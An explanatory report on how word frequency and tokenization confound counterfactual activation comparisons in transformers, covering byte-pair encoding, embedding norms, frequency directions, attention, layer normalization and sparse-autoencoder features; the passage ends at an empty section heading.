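# Word frequency and tokenization in counterfactual comparisons of transformer activations

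## What is compared, and what else changes when a word is replaced?

A counterfactual comparison of activations is a method for finding out what a language model represents. A researcher edits a few words of a text to change one property, called the concept, such as the text's sentiment or the gender of the person it describes. The researcher then runs the model on both versions and compares the activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally. The two versions form a counterfactual pair and should differ only in the concept. The concept effect is the part of the difference in activations that is due to the concept.

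If the two texts in a pair differed only in the concept, the whole difference in activations would be the concept's effect. Real pairs almost never meet that standard. The substitute word is often rarer than the original, and the model may receive it as several tokens where the original was one. Both differences can change the activations regardless of what the words mean.

### From text to tokens

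Current language models are transformers, neural networks that process a text as a sequence of tokens. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens from a fixed list called the vocabulary. *Tokenization*, a university lecture (Liu, 2025), describes a token as a "word" unit with its own embedding, a vector of learned numbers that stands for the token when it enters the model. GPT-2, an older model that researchers still use for many experiments, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, according to documentation from the model-hosting company Hugging Face.

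A token can be a whole word, a piece of a word or a single character. The guide *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025) shows that GPT-2's tokenizer splits the word "Tokenization" into two tokens, while " is", including the space before it, is one. The token count of a word or text is the number of tokens a given tokenizer splits it into. The same word can have a different token count in another model.

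The usual way to build a vocabulary is byte-pair encoding, originally a method of data compression. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted it to text because translation models of the time had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 whole words and no good way to handle other words. The procedure first splits every word into characters and adds an end-of-word marker. It then counts all neighbouring pairs of symbols, weighting each word by how often it occurs, and merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol. It repeats the counting and merging for as many rounds as the designer has chosen.

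The demonstration program by Sennrich and colleagues runs ten merges on a text of four distinct words: "newest" occurs six times, "low" five times, "widest" three times and "lower" twice. The pair "e" + "s" occurs nine times, six in "newest" and three in "widest". No pair occurs more often, so the program merges it first. The next two merges produce "est" and then "est·", where the dot marks the end of a word. The two after that produce "lo" and "low", each of which occurs seven times.

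| Merges so far | newest (6) | low (5) | widest (3) | lower (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | n e w e s t · | l o w · | w i d e s t · | l o w e r · |
| 3 | n e w est· | l o w · | w i d est· | l o w e r · |
| 5 | n e w est· | low · | w i d est· | low e r · |
| 8 | newest· | low · | w i d est· | low e r · |
| 10 | newest· | low· | wi d est· | low e r · |

After ten merges, the two most frequent words are single tokens, while "widest" takes three tokens and "lower" takes four, counting the end marker. A rare word occurs too few times to cause merges by itself, so it gets longer pieces only where it shares them with more common words. *Learning variable length units for SMT between related languages* (2016) states that the most frequent words generally become single units and rare words become combinations of units. This is only a tendency, because a short rare word may still be a single token,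 and the tokenizer's counts come from the text its designers chose, which may differ from the model's training text.

Current models have larger vocabularies with the same structure. In the tokenizer file that Ollama distributes for Gemma 4, a model family from Google, the first learned entries are " t", "in", " a" and "er". The word " the" is 13th, and " people" is 838th.

### Activations and four ways to compare them

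A transformer passes each token's embedding through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to the vector. The running sum is called the residual stream. In this report, "activation" means the residual stream vector for one token position at one layer, unless the text names another part of the model. The layers also carry information between positions. In models that predict the next token, this information flows only forward, so the activation at a word depends on that word and the words before it, but not on any that follow.

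A text of twenty tokens has twenty activations at every layer. A researcher who wants one vector per text can take the activation at the last token or average the activations over all tokens, which is called mean pooling. The resulting vector is $h$ for the original text and $h'$ for the edited text. Researchers commonly compare the two in four ways.

The distance $\lVert h' - h \rVert$ measures how far the edit moved the activation, but not in which direction. The norm $\lVert h \rVert$ is the length of a single activation, and some comparisons only measure whether it grew or shrank. *MindCraft* (2025), for example, changes "The movie was great" to "The movie was terrible", keeps every other token the same, and subtracts the original result from the counterfactual one.

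**Probe score.** A probe is a small classifier that reads a concept off an activation. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, writes the score as

$$s(h) = w^{\top} z(h) + b,$$

where $z$ puts the components of the activation on a common scale and the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from texts with known labels. The comparison is then $s(h') - s(h)$. Klein divides the average change by the gap between the mean scores of the two classes, so that a value of 1 means that the edit shifted the score as much as a change of class would.

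**Concept vector.** Here the researcher averages the activations of many texts with the concept, subtracts the average for texts without it, and uses the difference as a direction for the concept. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) contains a typical case. A language model wrote 125 short stories for each of 23 emotions, 2,875 in all, and a second model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, processed them. For each emotion $e$ the researchers mean-pooled the activations of every story at layer 21 of 32, starting from the fiftieth token, and averaged over the stories:

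$$\mu_e = \frac{1}{125} \sum_{i=1}^{125} h_i^{(e)}.$$

The vector for an emotion is $\mu_e$ minus the average over all 23 emotions. On this measure, a new text counts as more joyful the further its activation lies along the joy vector.

**Activity of sparse-autoencoder features.** A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network trained to decompose activations. *Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes the common design, in which an encoder computes feature values $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e)$ from the activation $h$ and a decoder rebuilds the activation as $W_d f + b_d$. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and training keeps most values at zero, so only a few features are active at a time. Each feature corresponds to one learned direction. Researchers compare which features are active in the two texts and how strongly, or they compare each feature's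 firing rate, which is the share of positions where it is active. They hope that each feature stands for one concept, but the same paper points out that the theoretical relation between features and human concepts remains unclear.

### One pair, several changes

A researcher studying how a model represents affection and its opposite might replace "love" with "abhor" in the sentence "I love my dog". GPT-2's tokenizer cuts the original sentence into four tokens, as the output in *gpt2 tokenization* shows, so the common word "love" is a single token. In this example, "abhor" is cut into two tokens, " ab" and "hor", but this split is illustrative, not the output of a particular tokenizer.

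| | I love my dog | I abhor my dog |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | affection | revulsion |
| Frequency of the verb | high | low |
| Surprisal of the verb | lower | probably higher |
| Token count | 4 | 5 (illustrative) |
| Positions of "my" and "dog" | third and fourth | fourth and fifth |

Only the first row describes the change that the researcher wanted.

Word frequency is how often a word occurs in the training text, and token frequency is the same count for a token. Researchers usually take the logarithm, because the counts range from a handful to billions. When a word is split into several tokens, its frequency can be very different from theirs. The token " ab" occurs whenever "abhor" does, and in other words too, so a rare word may consist of fairly common tokens. Frequency is worth tracking because it is associated with systematic differences in the size and direction of activations.

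Surprisal is a different quantity. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a token in its context:

$$-\log p(\text{token} \mid \text{preceding tokens}).$$

With logarithms to base 2, a token with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. Rare words tend to have high surprisal, but so does a common word in the wrong place, such as "the" directly after "I". Replacing a word can also change the surprisal of other words in the sentence. People write "I love my dog" far more often than "I abhor my dog", so "dog" probably has higher surprisal in the second sentence.

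The last row of the table shows that "my" and "dog" each move one position to the right, which is easy to overlook because both sentences end in "my dog". If the researcher compares activations position by position, the third activation of the original belongs to "my" and the third of the edited text to "hor". Token alignment compares "dog" with "dog" instead, but the two activations still follow different contexts of different lengths. Mean pooling compares an average over four activations with an average over five.

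### Why language models write the edits

*CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2021) defines a counterfactual text as one in which a single concept changes and everything else stays equal. Having human editors write such texts was too slow and expensive for large datasets, and the generative models of the day were too weak to write realistic texts under such constraints. The paper therefore changed the model's representation of the text instead of the text itself.

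Language models have since removed that obstacle, because they can rewrite thousands of texts cheaply and fluently. *FitCF* (2025), for example, prompts a model to "make minimal changes" to an input so that its category changes. According to the survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Models and Causal Inference in Collaboration*, a counterfactual text should belong to a different class than the original, differ from it only by minimal lexical changes, and remain plausible. Other researchers have language models write whole texts for concept vectors. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) describes and reuses a recipe by Sofroniew and colleagues, who forbade the writing model to name the emotion or any direct synonym, so that the vectors would reflect emotions and not emotion words. This rule is hard to enforce. The researchers who reused the recipe had to discard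 493 of 1,300 generated texts, almost all because they named an emotion.

The word "minimal" in these instructions refers to the text as a person reads it. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) measures it by similarity of meaning and by closeness,

$$1 - \frac{\text{edit distance}(x, x')}{\max(|x|, |x'|)}.$$

"I abhor my dog" differs from "I love my dog" in one of four words, so their closeness, counted in words, is 0.75. "I hate my dog" is equally close to "I love my dog", although "hate" is much more common than "abhor" and may well be a single token.

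Automatic checks on the editor's work also often stay at this level. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), the language model Claude Opus rewrites texts to change or remove every sign of a person's gender and is required to leave everything else unchanged, even awkward phrasing. Each rewrite must pass five automatic checks, one of which requires a word count between 0.75 and 1.30 times that of the original. None of the five concerns token count or word frequency. A check on tokens would have to be specific to the model under study. For example, *Negative Before Positive* (2026) compares the probabilities that models give to words such as "happy" and "sorry", and it uses only words that are a single token for the model at hand, so the number of usable words varies from model to model.

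Language models also don't reliably preserve meaning when they should. Klein had one add or remove negations in product reviews while preserving the opinion, for example by turning "doesn't work" into "fails". Two language models, including the one that wrote the edits, then filtered the results. Two language-model readers still rated between 12% and 22% of the edits that passed as broken or as changing the opinion, its intensity or a fact. The model that writes the text can also leave its own traces, so *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) uses emotion stories by two different models to separate findings about emotion from artefacts of the corpus.

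### A compound change

A nuisance, in Klein's terms, is a property that is distinct from the target concept but may be correlated with it. The term also covers word frequency and token count when an edit changes them and they may affect the measurement. To measure how much editing alone changes a score, Klein uses placebo edits, which replace neutral words with synonyms without changing the concept or the named nuisance.

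Frequency and token count differ from ordinary confounders because they are properties of the very word that the researcher replaces. In the running example of Feder and colleagues, the politician whom an article discusses influences the author's choice of adjectives and much else in the text, but an editor can change the adjectives and keep the politician. An editor who replaces "love" with "abhor" cannot keep the frequency of "love", and the model responds to all the differences between the two words. Frequency and token count can also act as ordinary confounders when the words for one side of a concept are rarer across an entire dataset than the words for the other. Within a single pair, however, they change along with the concept, so the assumption that a concept can change alone, which *CausaLM* makes explicitly, does not hold for the words that carry it.

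The researcher can still choose which properties change together. Frequency matching means picking a substitute about as common as the original word. "Hate" is much closer in frequency to "love" than "abhor" is, but it is also plainer and arguably weaker than "abhor". English has no verb with the same meaning as "abhor" that is as common as "love".

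## How does token frequency shape the size and direction of activations?

Replacing "love" with the rarer "abhor" can change both the length and the direction of a model's vectors, but the effect depends on which vectors a researcher measures. A token's embedding is the same in every text, whereas attention, the part of a layer that moves information between positions, computes new vectors for each text. The residual stream accumulates both. Frequent tokens can have shorter vectors than rare ones in one of these places and longer vectors in another, so a result for embeddings does not necessarily hold for activations deeper in the model.

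### The length of embeddings

A language model has an input embedding matrix and an output embedding matrix. The output matrix contains a vector $w_i$ for each token, which the model multiplies by the final activation $h$ to get that token's score, or logit, $z_i = w_i^{\top} h$, as a candidate for the next position. A softmax function then turns all the logits into probabilities. In models with tied embeddings, the input and output matrices are the same. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-2 and the smaller Qwen3 models tie the two matrices, while Llama 3 and the larger Qwen3 models keep them separate.

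Researchers often claim that frequent tokens have shorter embeddings than rare ones. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) build on this claim in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, citing work from 2021 and 2023. GPT-2 fits the claim. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) found that the numbers in a GPT-2 token's embedding have a smaller variance the more often the token occurs. A smaller variance makes the embedding shorter if the mean of its numbers is near zero.

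Two other studies from 2026 found different patterns. Lopardo and colleagues plotted embedding length against token frequency early in the training of OLMo-1B, after 10,000 steps (20 billion tokens). OLMo-1B is an open model with a billion parameters and has tied and untied versions. *TIDE* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026) sorted the tokens of a Llama-style model of the same size into ten groups by frequency in Wikipedia text and averaged the embedding lengths in each group.

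| Embeddings | Change in length from rare to frequent tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, tied | falls (correlation of variance with frequency: −0.63) | Kamoda and colleagues |
| OLMo-1B, untied, input | almost none; most lengths lie between 0.8 and 1.0 | Lopardo and colleagues |
| OLMo-1B, untied, output | rises up to about 10,000 occurrences, then falls | Lopardo and colleagues |
| OLMo-1B, tied | rises up to about 10,000 occurrences, then falls | Lopardo and colleagues |
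| Llama-style model, 1 billion parameters | rises throughout | Jaiswal and colleagues |

These results can all be correct. When a curve rises and then falls, a single correlation can be positive or negative, depending on how many tokens lie on each side of the peak. The models also differ in their training, and the researchers counted frequencies in different texts. On the OLMo curve, replacing a token that occurs a million times with one that occurs 10,000 times would tend to lengthen the embedding, while going from 10,000 occurrences to 100 would tend to shorten it. Researchers who need to know the sign of the effect have to measure it in the model they are studying.

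Bernas and colleagues measured how much each token's embedding moves during training by computing its mean distance from its own average across many saved stages. In Pythia and SmolLM2, two families of models that predict the next token, this distance had a correlation of about −0.5 with log frequency, so the embeddings of frequent tokens tended to stay closer to their average. In EuroBERT, a multilingual family that learns by filling in hidden words, the correlation was −0.2 for the smaller model and 0.1 for the larger. They suggest that EuroBERT's training objective and balanced mix of languages weaken the effect. They still count EuroBERT as a weaker case of the same pattern because the smallest and largest distances in the larger model show a slight trend in the expected direction, although its correlation of 0.1 has the opposite sign. These figures measure stability over training, not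 the length of the vectors or whether the influence of frequency fades from layer to layer.

### Why tied embeddings resemble output embeddings

The difference between the OLMo matrices comes from the way training updates them. After each prediction, training adjusts the model's numbers along a gradient, which indicates how a small change in each number would affect the error. For the logit of token $i$, the gradient is

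$$p_i - y_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token and $y_i$ is 1 if the token really came next and 0 if it did not. Every token has some probability, so every row of the output matrix receives a gradient at every prediction. A row of the input matrix receives one only when its token occurs in the text, and that gradient has to pass back through all the layers.

In the untied OLMo-1B, the output matrix therefore changed faster than the input matrix. After 20,000 steps, the output embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.56 with their random starting values, compared with 0.87 for the input embeddings. In the tied version, the input and output gradients act on the same matrix, and about 70% of the total gradient norm during the first 1,000 steps came from the output side. After a linear alignment, the tied embeddings were more similar to the untied output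 embeddings (0.72) than to the untied input embeddings (0.53).

Lopardo and colleagues also tested the cause directly by multiplying the input gradients by five in a new training run. Similarity to the untied input matrix rose from 0.216 to 0.222, and similarity to the output matrix fell from 0.384 to 0.369. Both changes were in the predicted direction, but they are small and come from a single run per setting.

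In a tied model, the frequency pattern of the output matrix therefore enters the residual stream with the input embeddings. In an untied model, the input embeddings have less of this pattern, at least in their length and early in training.

### How rare tokens fare in training

Rare tokens receive far fewer updates to their input embeddings. Jaiswal and colleagues calculate the expected number for a token $v$ as

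$$N_v = \tau \left(1 - (1 - f_v)^{BT}\right),$$

where $\tau$ is the number of training steps, $f_v$ the token's share of all positions and $BT$ the number of tokens per step. Their example has 200 billion training tokens and 16,384 tokens per step, which makes about 12.2 million steps. The rarest tokens, with a share of $8.3 \times 10^{-9}$, receive about 1,660 updates. A token with a share of 0.0083 occurs in practically every batch, so by the formula it receives about 12.2 million. The paper's own table gives 1.66 billion for such tokens, because it uses an approximation that is valid only for rare ones. Even with the lower number, common tokens get about 7,000 times as many updates as the rarest.

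Weight decay, a common training rule, adds to the difference because it shrinks the model's weights by a small fraction at every step, whether or not a token occurs. The rarest tokens in the example occur about once every 7,350 steps. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay setting of 0.1, both chosen here for illustration, each step multiplies the vector by 0.99997, so the input embedding of one of these tokens loses about 20% of its length between occurrences. Frequent tokens can make up for the loss because they keep receiving new gradients. *TIDE* shows that the embeddings of rare tokens get shorter during training while those of common tokens get longer, although it does not isolate weight decay as the cause. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Pinto and colleagues in which weight decay disproportionately harmed rare tokens without visibly affecting the average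 training error.

The optimizer, the rule that converts gradients into updates, matters as well. Most language models train with Adam or a similar method, which divides each update by a running estimate of recent gradient sizes. A rare token has a small positive gradient on most steps and a large negative one when it finally occurs. The large gradient raises the running estimate at once, so Adam shrinks exactly the update that would raise the token's logit. As the estimate decays, the small downward updates become relatively larger. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, derives the consequence for RMSProp, a simpler relative of Adam, and a token that occurs at regular intervals. In the limit of long intervals, training settles at a probability that equals the token's true frequency times

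$$\rho(\kappa) = \frac{\kappa}{2(e^{\kappa/2} - 1)}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{1 - \beta_2}{q B},$$

where $q$ is the token's frequency, $B$ the number of tokens per step and $\beta_2$ a setting that controls how long the running estimate remembers old gradients. At $\kappa = 1$ the token ends up with 77% of the probability it should have, and at $\kappa = 10$ with about 3%. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$ and 4,096 tokens per step, $\kappa$ exceeds 1 for every token rarer than about 12 in a million.

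In simulations with random intervals, the bias at high $\kappa$ was even larger than the formula predicts. Kar tested the theory on a model of bare token frequencies and on a small language model with artificial data, so the size of the bias in a large commercial model is unknown. The same mechanism also shifts the average output embedding. In an untied model without weight decay, this common shift doesn't change the predicted probabilities because it adds the same amount to every logit. In a tied model, the shifted vectors also serve as the input embeddings.

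### A direction for frequency

Frequency also influences the direction of embeddings. One way to find the direction associated with frequency is to compute the principal components of an embedding matrix, which are the axes along which the embeddings vary most, and linearly regress the tokens' values on each component against the logarithm of token frequency. The components with a statistically significant relation then yield a single direction. An embedding's position along it typically has a correlation of about 0.9 with log frequency, for both input and output matrices, across 20 models with 10 million to 70 billion parameters.

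The training text of most of these models is not public, so the frequencies come from a collection of English web pages instead. The correlation is weakest for CodeGemma, a family of programming models whose training text probably differs most from those pages. It is strongest in a small model trained only on Shakespeare, for which exact counts exist.

The prediction objective explains why output embeddings have such a direction. Since $p_i$ is proportional to $e^{z_i}$, the logarithm of a token's probability is its logit minus a term that is the same for all tokens. A model whose predictions match the training text on average must therefore give frequent tokens higher logits. The simplest way is a component $\bar{h}$ that all final activations share, together with output embeddings for which

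$$w_i^{\top} \bar{h} \approx \log f_i + \text{constant}.$$

*Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (2024) reports such a log-linear relation along a common direction in GPT-2, Pythia, BERT and other models. It also reports that models learn token frequencies very early in training.

In GPT-2 small, much of the shared component is a constant vector that the model adds just before it computes the logits. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, found a rank correlation of 0.78 between word frequency and the product of this vector with each word's embedding. When they removed the vector, the model predicted rare words too often, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence between its average predictions and the word frequencies of its training text grew from 0.14 to 0.83. In the two largest GPT-2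 models, the divergence grew only from 0.14 to 0.17, so other parts of those models must be mostly responsible for matching predictions to word frequency.

The final activation at a position is used to predict the next word, whose frequency can differ from that of the word at that position. In the base version of BERT, final activations are almost perpendicular to the frequency direction before the model adds its constant vector, with an average absolute cosine of 0.08. But in Pythia-410M, *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues) identifies neurons in the last layers that raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to its log frequency. When the model is uncertain, its predictions move closer to the plain token frequencies. An edit that makes the next word harder to predict might therefore shift the final activations along the frequency direction,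 even if the old and new words are equally common.

### What attention passes on

An edited word affects the activations at other positions only through attention. The output of one attention unit, or head, at position $i$ is a weighted sum over the positions it can read:

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} f(x_j).$$

The attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ determines how much of the vector $f(x_j)$ is added at position $i$. This vector is a learned linear function of the activation at position $j$. A word can have a large influence because its weight is high or because its vector is long.

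Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured both factors in BERT, a 2018 model that reads text in both directions. They used 992 Wikipedia passages and averaged the results over all heads. The length of $f(x)$ had a rank correlation of 0.75 with frequency rank, where the most frequent word has rank 1, so rarer words tended to have longer vectors. For the attention weight, the correlation was only 0.06. BERT therefore limits the contribution of frequent words mainly by giving them shorter vectors. Part of the contrast comes from full stops, commas and BERT's special marker tokens, which are very frequent and combine high weights with short vectors. Without them, the correlations are 0.69 for length and 0.28 for weight, so attention weights also favour rarer words somewhat.

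If a researcher replaces a common word with a rare one, the activations of the surrounding words may therefore change more than if the substitute were common and changed the meaning equally. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019) supports this with a different measurement. It blocked the other positions from reading one token and recorded how much their activations changed. Rare tokens generally had more influence than frequent ones, and in a model that predicts the next token, their influence was extreme at every layer. A model trained to fill in hidden words did not show this pattern in its lower layers. These experiments used small models from before 2021, and the exact correlations may differ in current ones.

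### What layer normalization removes

Current models normalize the residual stream before each attention or feed-forward step reads it. In GPT-2's version, layer normalization subtracts the mean of the activation's components, divides by their standard deviation and applies learned constants:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x - m(x)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \epsilon}} \odot \gamma + \beta.$$

Llama-style models use a variant that skips the subtraction. In both versions, doubling the length of an activation barely changes the output, because the tiny constant $\epsilon$ is the only part that does not scale. A difference in length alone therefore has almost no effect on the next step in the layer.

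The difference in length remains in the residual stream, however, because normalization applies only to the copy that the layer reads. It can also become a difference in direction. Suppose two embeddings point the same way, one with length 1 and the other with length 2. Their normalized copies are identical, so the layer adds the same vector to both. If that vector has length 1 and is perpendicular to the embeddings, it turns the shorter activation by 45 degrees and the longer one by only 27 degrees, so normalization no longer makes the two equal.

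Activations differ along the frequency direction from the start of the network, because normalization equalizes the length of embeddings but mostly preserves their direction. Kamoda and colleagues found that a token's frequency can still be recovered from GPT-2's embeddings after layer normalization makes them similar in length.

Length can also carry information that the model uses. Stolfo and colleagues describe "entropy neurons" in the last layer of GPT-2, Llama 2 and several other models. These neurons add a long vector in directions that the output matrix maps to almost zero. The final normalization then divides the activation by a larger number, which pulls the logits closer together with little change in their order and makes the model less confident. Scaling all activations to length 1 therefore removes not only the differences in length due to frequency but also those that affect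 the model's confidence.

### How far the influence of frequency reaches

The influence of frequency is strongest near the input. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *How is BERT surprised?*, measured how unusual an activation is at each layer of BERT and two similar models, RoBERTa and XLNet. They fitted a multivariate normal distribution to the activations from 1,000 ordinary sentences. Then they scored every token in 5,000 new sentences by the negative log probability of its activation under that distribution:

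$$G = -\log p(y \mid \hat{\mu}, \hat{\Sigma}).$$

This score measures how far an activation lies from the centre of the distribution, relative to how much activations normally vary in each direction. It differs from a token's surprisal in context. In the lower layers, the score correlated strongly with log frequency, with rare tokens near the edge of the distribution and frequent tokens near the centre. The correlation weakened in the upper layers and eventually disappeared in XLNet, though a small correlation remained up to the last layer in BERT and RoBERTa.

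Li and colleagues could not explain the decline. Running text consists mostly of frequent tokens, so the centre of the distribution lies close to them, which favours a high correlation wherever rare and frequent tokens occupy different regions. The measure also does not capture length, because a long activation can lie in a direction where long activations are normal. The results therefore show that rare tokens stand out less at higher layers, but frequency may still affect the activations there.

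In *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025) replaced single tokens in the input to a BERT model adapted to film reviews. Each replacement was the vocabulary entry whose embedding pointed in the most similar direction. Replacing a rarer token changed the embeddings more, perhaps because rare tokens have fewer close neighbours. In a second test, the change grew with each layer except the last, but this test used only the replacements with the smallest initial effect, mostly punctuation marks and numbers.

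Jaiswal and colleagues found nearly the opposite in their Llama-style model. When they inserted pairs such as "ibuprofen" and "acetaminophen" into the same sentences, the distance between the two activations stayed close to zero until the last few layers.

Raw distances are hard to compare between layers because the residual stream may grow with depth. In GPT-2 XL, its norm increases by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, almost fivefold in total, so the distance between two activations at a constant angle would grow by the same factor. Dividing the distance by the norm of the activations at each layer corrects for this.

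Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, avoid the problem by scaling every text's vector to length 1. They tested newer models, including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, with groups of three texts: an original $a$, a paraphrase $p$ with the same meaning, and a distractor $d$ with similar wording but a different meaning. For "A dog chases a cat", for instance, the paraphrase could be "A hound runs after a kitten" and the distractor "A cat chases a dog". A layer passes the test if the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor:

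$$\text{dist}(a, p) < \min\{\text{dist}(a, d),\ \text{dist}(p, d)\}.$$

Models passed more often in later layers but still failed often there, especially when only an attribute or a relation had changed. Even models built to compare meanings failed on such cases, although they were nearly perfect when the distractor named a different entity. A counterfactual pair resembles an original and its distractor, since a minimal edit keeps most words and changes part of the meaning. The shared words can keep the two vectors close even in late layers, which makes the concept effect look small compared with ordinary differences in wording.

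The test concerns wording in general and did not vary frequency, but a second experiment in the same paper is more relevant to frequency. Rizwan and colleagues trained linear probes to identify the input token from its activation at each layer. The probes were very accurate in the first layers, least accurate around the middle, and more accurate again later before declining near the output. Frequency is a fixed property of a token, so wherever a probe can identify the token, the activation must also contain information about its frequency. Comparing activations at a deeper layer therefore does not guarantee that frequency no longer matters, and the middle layers may be less affected than some later ones.

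No direct measurement of activation length against token frequency seems to be available for the middle layers of current next-token models. Research on length in these models has looked at other causes. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) links activation length in Qwen3 models to how intensively the model is reasoning, and compares answers with and without a written-out chain of thought. If length depends on the kind of text the model is producing, a fair test of frequency would have to compare rare and common tokens within the same kind of text.

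Outliers are another difficulty. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that a few tokens have extremely long activations in the intermediate layers of many models. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, some are longer than 500, and these all point in nearly the same direction, with an average angle of 3.1 degrees between them. A few of these tokens could determine a frequency group's average length, so a study would have to exclude them or report medians.

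## Do sparse-autoencoder features respond to tokens or to concepts?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits an activation into thousands of features. This only partly separates changes in wording from changes in concept, because SAE training favours features for common words and phrases.

### How an edit changes feature activity

The encoder computes the activity of each feature $j$ separately:

$$f_j(h) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(w_j^{\top}(h - b) + c_j\right).$$

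Here $w_j$ is the feature's weight vector, and $b$ and $c_j$ are constants. The feature is on when the dot product of $w_j$ and $h - b$ exceeds $-c_j$.

Suppose that $c_j = -2$ and that an edit raises the dot product from 1.5 to 2.5. The feature switches on, with an activity of 0.5. If the same edit raises the dot product from 4 to 5, the feature was already on and its activity grows from 2 to 3. The activation moved equally far in both cases, so a count of features that switch on or off depends partly on how close they were to zero. For a feature that is on in both texts, the change is

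$$f_j(h') - f_j(h) = w_j^{\top}(h' - h).$$

This includes every change the edit made to the activation, so a shift along the frequency direction affects every feature whose weights are not perpendicular to that direction.

SAEs differ in how they decide which features stay on. A TopK SAE keeps only the $K$ most active features at each position. He, Shu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Llama Scope* that a feature can then be off just because others are stronger, so after training they replace this rule with a threshold that leaves an average of $K$ features on at each position. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each feature.

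*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses JumpReLU SAEs with 425,984 features across 26 layers. Between 10,700 and 31,100 of these features (2.5% to 7.3%) differ between an original input and its altered version. With this many differences, a list of changed features is only a starting point for finding the ones that respond to the concept.

### Firing rate and token frequency

Firing rate is specific to a feature in a particular SAE, whereas token frequency depends only on the text and is the same for every SAE. The terms are easy to confuse. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), for example, calls the firing rate "activation frequency" and classes a feature as dense if it fires at more than 10% of positions.

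The two quantities are related by

$$r_j = \sum_v p_v\, a_{jv},$$

where $p_v$ is the frequency of token $v$ as a share of all positions and $a_{jv}$ is the share of its occurrences at which feature $j$ is active. A feature that is active at every occurrence of one word, and nowhere else, has the same firing rate as the word's frequency, perhaps 0.01%. A feature that is active at 1% of the occurrences of words that make up 1% of the text also has a firing rate of 0.01%, but it depends on context. A low firing rate therefore doesn't show whether a feature belongs to a rare token or to a rare use of common ones.

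### Features that a single token can activate

Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, tested how many features activate without context. They ran each token in GPT-2's vocabulary through the model with only the beginning-of-text marker before it. In a widely used SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, 76% of the features were active for at least one token. Of the first 21 features, which they inspected by hand, nine responded to a single token or word, such as "told" or "recipe", and four to a set of tokens, such as "weeks", "months" and "years".

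A feature can be active for an isolated word and also for a longer passage with a related meaning, so the 76% does not mean that three quarters of the features represent only tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that between 35% and 45% of the features mainly reconstruct common single tokens. A minority of features were not active for any of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and these showed more interesting semantic behaviour.

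They attribute the pattern to two causes. First, an activation tends to resemble the one that its token produces without context. In every model and layer they tested, including late layers, the closest context-free activation to more than 20% of final activations came from the same last token or a near-identical spelling. Second, some short sequences occur in the training text over a million times more often than an arbitrary one. An SAE is trained to minimize its average reconstruction error, and reproducing the most frequent activations reduces that error most.

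If this explanation is right, the SAE should handle frequent sequences better than rare ones. Consistent with this, Dooms and Wilhelm found that more frequent n-grams (sequences of $n$ tokens) had smaller reconstruction errors and activated fewer features. Frequency affected the error less for pairs of tokens than for single tokens, perhaps because common pairs consist of common tokens.

### What to expect from a rarer phrase

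These findings predict what happens when an edit introduces a rarer phrase. Let $A$ be the set of features that are active at the edited position in the original text, and $A'$ the set in the edited text. The number that switch on minus the number that switch off is always

$$|A' \setminus A| - |A \setminus A'| = |A'| - |A|.$$

If a common phrase activates 30 features, a rare one activates 45, and they share 20, then replacing the common phrase with the rare one switches 25 features on and 10 off. The surplus of 15 is the difference in the number of active features, which a difference in frequency can cause even if the phrases mean the same thing. A researcher who counts new features as evidence of a new concept would overestimate the concept effect, and would get the opposite result by replacing the rare phrase with the common one.

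This surplus cannot appear in a TopK SAE that always keeps exactly $K$ features, because frequency can then change which features are active but not how many.

A rare phrase also leaves more of its activation unexplained. If $e$ is the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct and $W_d$ is the decoder matrix, then

$$h' - h = W_d\,(f' - f) + (e' - e).$$

The larger error for the rare phrase means that a comparison of features may miss more of what the edit changed.

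An edit may also change which kind of feature is active. According to Dooms and Wilhelm, the most common tokens have a feature to themselves, while less common ones share a feature with tokens of similar meaning. Replacing "love" with "abhor" could therefore switch off a feature for the word "love" and switch on one for several verbs of dislike. The second feature would look more like a concept, but the difference might only reflect how often the SAE saw each word. Dooms and Wilhelm did not test edits, so these predictions still need to be checked on counterfactual pairs.

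### Features for a single word

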